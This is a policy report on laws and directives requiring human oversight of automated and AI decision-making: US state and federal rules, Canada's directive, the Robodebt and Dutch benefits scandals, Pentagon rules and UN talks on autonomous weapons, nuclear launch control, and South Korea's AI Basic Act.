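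In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress prevent states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The limit on burdening AI use is the greater threat to oversight duties because it concerns deployers. A landlord may lawfully refuse a tenant after reading her file, so Congress or a court would have to decide whether a right to human review unduly burdens a landlord who uses software to do the same. A review required only on request, and only if commercially reasonable, would be easier to defend than a ban on automated refusals. But the White House's recommendations have no legal force of their own.

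On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act. The company argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that the act's discrimination rules would force it to redesign its product to reflect the state's views. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Three days later, at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, the court suspended enforcement.

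SB 26-189 removed the provisions at the centre of the case, so xAI would need new arguments to block the replacement. The review right is a weak target for a free speech claim, because it governs what a landlord or employer does after using a tool, not what a developer's model may output. The developer's duty to supply documentation is more open to challenge, since xAI could call it compelled speech. But the act does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use, so xAI might struggle to show that the act burdens such a product.

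The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement stems from the executive order, which asked the commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. That theory applies poorly to human oversight, because a reviewer who accepts a tenant the software recommended rejecting changes the company's decision without altering the software's output. A policy statement also has less authority than a regulation, and courts would decide for themselves whether federal law overrode a state's.

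The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing duties on AI developers, though in November 2026 the proposal shifted towards a national minimum that states may exceed. Even a ban on state duties for developers would leave most oversight duties in place, because they fall on deployers such as insurers and landlords, but it could weaken them indirectly. Colorado relies on developers to tell deployers about a tool's limitations and how to review its results. If federal law cancelled that duty for ordinary scoring tools, a landlord would still owe an applicant a meaningful review but might not be able to get the information the reviewer needs.

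### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. A broad moratorium on state AI laws, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, now has little chance before 2029 because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. Congress is more likely to compromise by adopting national rules for the most powerful AI models and overriding state laws on the same subject. Whether such a law affected state requirements for human review would depend on how it defined that subject.

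Trump can still block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in both houses, so a strong national oversight mandate is also unlikely before 2029. He also controls the Justice Department, whose task force can keep challenging state laws whatever Congress does. The November 2028 elections will bring in a new president and Congress about a year before the test date of 1 January 2030. That leaves enough time to pass a law, but little time for its duties to take effect.

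### One national rule or many state rules

Differences between state laws make compliance difficult for companies that operate nationally. If an employer uses one recruitment system everywhere and a recruiter reads every file, it may owe a rejected applicant in Denver a notice, an explanation and a review, but owe an applicant in Los Angeles none of these because of the recruiter's involvement. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes disclosure requirements, safeguards and restrictions that vary by state, and notes that no uniform federal framework governs AI at work. A national rule could also benefit the people affected by these decisions, since a tenant's right to a human review may currently depend on which state the flat is in.

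As with the health insurance laws, the argument is weaker for the human review itself. Colorado's and California's standards for reviewers overlap, so an employer that properly trained one group of reviewers would satisfy much of both, although it would still have to give separate notices and meet separate deadlines.

Those who want states to keep their powers, such as EPIC, can also argue that overriding state laws without replacing them would leave many people unprotected. No federal law gives rejected tenants or job applicants a general right to human review. State laws are also easier to correct. Colorado found its first act unworkable, or at least politically unsustainable, and replaced it within two years without affecting people in other states.

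The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a national rule would be a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would extend some protection to every state, but companies would still face stricter rules in places like Colorado. If the rule were a maximum, companies would get the uniformity they want, but no state could require more of a human reviewer than Congress did.

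## Government agencies' rules for their own decisions

Colorado's review right does not apply to the state's own agencies, and California's privacy rules cover only businesses. National governments often regulate their own use of software through internal directives, which ministers or senior officials can issue without a legislative vote. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The American equivalent requires human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal, but gives agencies wide discretion over which systems it covers.

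### Two benefits scandals

Campaigners and officials often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as reasons for such rules. Removing human checks caused much of the damage in Australia, but in the Netherlands caseworkers were examining files throughout.

Australia used the Robodebt system from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often showed only a yearly total, which the system spread evenly across the year. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second, the system would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight and calculate a debt, even though she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits.

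Staff used to investigate such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for payroll records. From 2016 the system contacted people automatically. If they did not respond or could not find old payslips, it could raise a debt that no officer had examined. The agency's caseload rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

But the scheme was unlawful because an average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A human check would not have fixed that, since an officer told to accept averages would have approved the same debts. People could also appeal to human tribunal members, who repeatedly set aside debts based on averages. The government kept using the method, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

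In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a debt raised under its automated Robodebt scheme was invalid. Under the scheme, it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted the idea and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. A narrower change to privacy law, which applies from 10 December 2026, requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate, but does not require a person to take part in those decisions.

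The Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small paperwork errors, and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits in full. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and for a time it counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Caseworkers examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see the reasons for those scores, according to a 2021 report by Amnesty International. Officials also believed that the law required full repayment, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019.

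The Dutch case is therefore better evidence about uninformed reviewers and a harsh law than about absent reviewers. The main legal changes were a 2020 amendment to the benefits law that allowed for hardship and a later law to compensate the parents. Neither created a new duty to have a person decide.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about clients or related assessments. It covers simple rule-based software, so it would have applied to Robodebt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision.

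Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Human role | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | Nobody |
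| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | None required | Nobody |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points and take the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | Same as level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Immigration decisions can illustrate all four levels, although the actual level depends on the department's answers. Software that gives an applicant two more weeks to send a missing document might be at level I. Software that approves routine visitor visas might be at level II and could approve them without an officer. Software that assesses whether to end someone's permanent residence would probably be at level III, and an officer would have to make the decision. Software used to reject asylum claims could be at level IV, because a wrong refusal might send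 someone back to persecution. An officer would also have to make that decision, and ministers would have to approve the software first.

Other duties increase with the level. Staff need no special training at level I, but at level IV they must take recurring courses and the department must be able to verify that they did. Outside experts must review systems at level II and above. At the higher levels, anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation with the refusal.

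The directive does not specify how much of the file the officer must read before making the final decision or how long the review should take, so an officer who approved the software's recommendations in bulk might comply. It is weaker in this respect than Colorado's definition of meaningful review, although it applies even if no one requests a review.

The scoring method creates another weakness. Level III starts above a risk score of 50%, but the tool cuts the score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards. A system with a risk score of 56% would drop to 47.6%, which moves it from level III to level II. The department could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision by documenting its consultations, data checks and similar precautions. That is defensible if the precautions reduce the risk, but the department answers the questions itself.

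### Compliance in Canada

In its published assessment, the immigration department rated its system for sorting visitor visa applications at level II. The department involves officers more than that level requires. The system can find that a straightforward application meets the eligibility criteria, but officers still check whether the applicant is admissible, and only an officer can refuse an application.

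The number of systems that lack an assessment is harder to determine. In April 2024, a register compiled by Canadian researchers listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published only about 20 assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools make no decisions about clients and others are older than the directive. But departments largely judge for themselves whether a tool is covered. For example, the immigration department maintained that the directive did not apply to Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool for processing visa applications in bulk, because officers made the decisions.

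The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times. The 2023 version strengthened several requirements, including those on bias testing, explanations and expert review. The secretariat then drafted *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) for a fourth review. An amended version appears to have taken effect in June 2025 and kept the four levels.

### What the American memorandum requires

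In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The memo sets one threshold instead of four levels. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

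The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits, risk assessments of immigrants, facial recognition by police and federal hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Systems that only follow rules written by people do not count as AI, so the memorandum would probably not cover an American equivalent of Robodebt. It also excludes national security systems, and its duties for high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

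For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but OMB does not define "suitable". Agencies must give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Under the memorandum, an agency could therefore let software refuse an application for public housing, provided that someone supervised the software and the applicant could get a human to review the refusal.

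Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that did not. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

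### What agencies have reported

Agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories and classified 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB's file, found only 16 of the 445 listed with an established process for appealing to a human reviewer. The entry was blank for 317, but a blank does not prove that no appeal exists, and many of the systems were not yet in use.

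Some agencies filled the gaps by the deadline. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The State Department still gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

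Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement reclassified a licence plate tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the information on its safeguards. The department marked the appeal process for an airport security screening tool as not applicable. It also retired a tool that scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, but gave no public reason linking this to the memorandum.

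Agencies have rarely needed waivers, because they can argue that a system is not high-impact. In the 2025 inventories they did so for 110 uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI played any part in the decision.

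In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). If officials approve the output without reading the underlying record, the use is high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

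This distinction is sensible in principle and close to the one in California's privacy rules. But the agency itself decides whether its officials review applications independently. If it decides that they do, it no longer has to test the tool or monitor its effects, which are the measures most likely to reveal that officials were actually following the software.

### What a directive lacks

Governments mostly enforce their own directives internally. Canada's Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and individual officials, and OMB can demand reports, but FedScoop's accounts of the missed deadline mention no penalty. The people affected generally cannot sue just because an official broke an internal rule. They can challenge the decision on other grounds, but the court may then give little weight to the use of software. In a 2023 case about a refused work permit, Canada's Federal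 Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but noted that an officer had made the decision and considered only whether it was reasonable and fair.

Statutes gave outsiders more power in both benefits scandals. Robodebt collapsed in court because social security law did not allow the government to base debts on averages. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data. An internal rule such as Canada's directive, which requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project, might not have stopped Robodebt. Australian government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was not lawful without new legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

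Directives are also easier to weaken. A new Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still protect the duties that M-25-21 imposes. They may not protect the department's own prohibitions, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

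M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration issued a year earlier. It kept much of the earlier text, including human review and appeals, but dropped the duties to notify people of unfavourable decisions and, where practicable, to let them choose a human instead. OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21 by early December 2026, and the personnel office was still applying it in August. A September 2026 order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but does not require them to reissue older documents, as Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains.

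Canadian ministers could withdraw their directive without asking Parliament, but since 2019 they have revised it instead. The American rule is more exposed to a change of government. The president who takes office in January 2029 could have OMB strengthen or rescind the memorandum within weeks. The duty to keep AI inventories is harder to abolish because Congress put it into statute, but that five-year provision will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

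## Human control over weapons and nuclear launch

Few of the laws described so far apply to weapons. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and international law already governs the conduct of war. The Act does apply if the police later use an army's image-recognition software to find suspects. Rules on human control of weapons come from military directives, arms treaties and the general law of war. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the best-known rule is an internal directive of the US Department of Defense.

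### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the revision kept this phrase, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

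The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. If an officer picks out one formation of enemy tanks and fires missiles that home in on it, the missiles are semi-autonomous, because a person selected the targets. If the officer instead sends a drone to patrol an area for two hours and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is an autonomous weapon, because the directive does not treat a type of tank as a specific target group. The directive permits both, even though nobody has to see a tank before the drone destroys it.

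The officer exercises judgment earlier, by choosing the area, time and kind of target in accordance with the law of war. The drone must keep to the limits the officer intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. American diplomats have said at the UN that human judgment means helping to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The officer resembles Baum and Laux's anticipatory overseer, who sets limits in advance.

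The directive never defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association pointed out after the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to remove the ambiguity. A flexible word is partly justified because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. But it also leaves the department to decide whether its own weapons comply.

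### Two rounds of approval

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The directive bans no weapons, though many people, including some in the department, believe it does, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

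In the first round, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they need evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review, and controls that trained operators can easily understand. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment require a new review, so a software update could trigger one.

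Some weapons skip the senior review:

| Kind of weapon | Operator's role | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an attack | Required, except for certain defensive systems that target only equipment |
| Other autonomous | None required after activation | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

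The defensive exception covers systems that protect bases, crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. This also applies to waivers under "any successor directive", but the act does not require the department to have a directive.

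Outsiders know little about how strictly officials apply these rules. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover law enforcement, border control, or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

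### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specify what should happen to the phrase about human judgment. It directs the military to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also requires AI systems to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. This requirement would be consistent with a rule that humans supervise AI systems, but would not require anyone to approve individual strikes.

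Much will depend on definitions, and there is little agreement on them, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. At present, an operator who approves hundreds of software-suggested targets a day can count as having selected them, and the weapon then needs no senior review. Before the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it protects civilians in countries that host American forces.

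Other changes are pushing towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine, which now refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Such systems would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply uncrewed weapons in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target date to begin operating is 1 October 2027. If the command succeeds, the senior officials will have far more weapons to review, and more reason to seek waivers or broader exceptions.

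### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

No American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, so a supplier that wants to rule them out has to rely on its contract. The AI company Anthropic tried this in 2026, asking for assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the department considered lawful. Since the directive permits autonomous weapons, that condition would have let the department decide whether to use Anthropic's models in them.

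Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage, and Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using its chatbot. Anthropic sued, but an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The June memorandum turned the department's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. Suppliers can still refuse to sell, but they are unlikely to be able to control how the military uses what they have sold. Under this policy, limits on autonomous weapons have to come from the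 department, Congress or a treaty.

Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a Senate bill, S. 4113, that would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force "without appropriate human judgment and supervision". The bill would write the directive's idea into law and add supervision, but keep the undefined word "appropriate". Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

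### Whether war is too fast for human approval

A missile flying just above the sea can leave a ship's crew less than a minute to react, so for decades navies have used guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. The April doctrine applies the same reasoning to warfare in general, warning that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

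Supporters of autonomy also point to the risk of losing communications. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Both armies there jam the radio links between drones and pilots, so a drone that needs a person's approval in the last seconds may never receive it. If only one army requires this approval, it may lose more drones and soldiers.

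The case for automatic missile defence is strong, but narrower than the doctrine suggests. These systems fire at objects that are already attacking, usually in a small area with few civilians. The directive exempts them from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. Their usefulness does not justify letting a drone choose whom to kill in a town, where the attacker can often wait.

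Legal critics of autonomous weapons rely on duties that already bind every army. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with such rules. Supporters answer that a commander can make the judgment before launch. That is plausible for a tank column in an empty desert, but much less so for a two-hour patrol over a town, because a school bus might park beside a tank after the commander has decided.

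Some people also object on ethical grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, because it cannot understand what it is doing or answer for it afterwards. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that frightened or vengeful soldiers kill civilians too, and that an accurate machine might kill fewer. If that proved true, people who think human responsibility matters in itself could still object, but requiring a human decision would mean more civilian deaths.

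However, requiring human approval does not always help. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The crew had very little time to check, and they fired, killing both airmen. When operators have only seconds to decide and depend on the machine for their information, limits on where a weapon may fire and what it may target could protect people better than requiring a person to approve each shot.

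American officials have not openly abandoned human control. In response to Bloomberg's report, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. But the official was describing current practice, which the approach in the doctrine might replace.

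### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. Definitions vary, but most require that the user understand how the weapon will behave, know enough about the place of attack to judge its effects, and limit its targets, area and time of operation. Many also require that someone can intervene after launch. Most definitions would not require a person to approve every strike.

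A UN expert group has been revising a draft text, and the 2025 versions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is a compromise between "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, and "control", which many supporters of a treaty prefer. Those versions would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and required states to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of operations with the rest. The Pentagon's directive already contains some of these rules. The main difference is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, while a binding treaty would create an obligation to other states.

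The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Under these rules, the patrolling drone might be allowed to attack tanks but never soldiers on foot. This avoids much of the argument about what "meaningful" or "appropriate" means, because it is easier to check what a weapon targets than how well a person used their judgment.

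About 100 states supported binding rules before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, despite its heavy use of drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). China has taken a middle position. In 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once started, a definition few real weapons would meet.

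In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. This number is not directly comparable with the 100 at the conference, because the Assembly has 193 members and an "instrument" need not be legally binding.

The review conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting off the problem.

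Both reactions are reasonable. The group is now tasked with writing an instrument, which it was not before, but states that oppose binding rules can still veto them in 2028. Any protocol adopted then would bind only the states that joined it, and would enter into force six months after the twentieth ratification, leaving little time before January 2030.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and military crews carry out the order. In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text.

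Congress enacted section 1638, but it is a statement of policy and contains no express prohibition. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1638* gives the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion. Section 1638 is therefore not a human-oversight mandate as this report defines one. S. 4113 would go further and bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

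Even that ban would not cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on would still legally be making the decision. Section 1638 protects the checking of orders from command authorities, but it does not require people to verify a warning before it reaches the president.

After President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement created no legal duty and no means of verification, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to it.

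### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

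The first version might require a person to take part in each decision to strike, while the second would let a general approve an operation once and leave thousands of strikes to autonomous weapons. The second version is compatible with Directive 3000.09 and the April doctrine, so the Pentagon might not have to change anything to comply.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and mentioned no specific military commitment. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it and how, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Unless they put it in writing, the narrower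 2024 statement remains their clearest joint public commitment.

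## South Korea, Brazil, China and Vietnam

Oversight mandates for civilian AI have spread unevenly beyond Europe and North America. South Korea and Vietnam have had supervision rules since early 2026, though South Korea's law covers far fewer systems in practice than its text suggests. People in China have been able to refuse some solely automated decisions since 2021. Brazil's bill is still in its lower house.

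### What counts as "high-impact" in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first general AI law in the world to take full effect. The Act requires human oversight only for "high-impact" AI. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, this means systems that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in an area the Act lists.

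There are ten such areas: energy, drinking water, health services, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren, and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions. The government can add others by decree.

The science ministry then narrowed the definition in a guideline. Park reports that the guideline largely excludes systems in which a person takes part in the decision. Hiring software counts as high-impact if it is fully automated, and health care software does if medical staff cannot actively intervene. The ministry told reporters in January that no service in the country was yet high-impact, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. It named driverless cars as a possible future case.

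The duty to supervise therefore applies mainly where a company has already removed people from the decision. A supplier of hiring software can avoid it if a recruiter makes the final choice. Under the guideline, however, it matters how far a person actually intervenes. A lawyer's column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), warns that if staff just copy the software's ranking, a human name on the approval form is unlikely to exempt the system.

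### Who has to supervise

Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange "human management and oversight". They must also have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, and keep documents that prove they took these measures. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Article 34 does not list what the people overseeing the AI must be able to do.

Under the ministry's guidelines, companies should decide when and how people intervene, inspect the system regularly, train staff, and build in error detection and a stop function. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the implementing decree requires companies to name a responsible manager and publish contact details. A draft of the decree described in Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* would also have made them post their main measures online. The act only lets the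 minister recommend that companies follow the detailed measures, so a company could try to meet Article 34 in another way.

Park uses the example of a hiring tool to show who owes these duties. One company develops the tool, a startup resells it, and an employer uses it on a job applicant. Under the EU AI Act, the developer and the employer have oversight duties, which protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's interpretation, the developer and the startup have the duties, and the employer is a "user" whom they must protect. The applicant is not a user, so most of the duties do not protect them.

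This is odd, because the startup has to arrange supervision of hiring decisions it never sees. Park argues that employers and lenders should put a person in the loop, while developers of safety-critical systems should supply people who can step in during an emergency. He also doubts that the ministry has read the statute correctly, and the ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm Shin & Kim translates the disputed category of business as "AI deployer", which suggests the employer. Park belongs to the presidential council that wants the act amended, so he is not neutral, but civil society groups have made a similar complaint. According to Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea’s ‘world-first’ AI law*, they object that the act protects hospitals and financial companies instead of the people AI harms.

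The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and autonomous ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. The ministry's main example of a future high-impact system may therefore face few requirements under Article 34.

South Korea's data protection law gives a rejected applicant a better chance of reaching a human. Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation. The organisation must then normally set the decision aside, have a person reconsider it, or explain it. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a specific law, so it will not cover many loan decisions.

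### Penalties and the first year

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, lists the three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. Failing to supervise a system is not one of them, so the ministry could fine a company for it only if the company ignored an order to correct the problem. An order to suspend the service would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

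The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year from January 2026, although the duties have been binding since then. It may extend this grace period, and until the grace period ends it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

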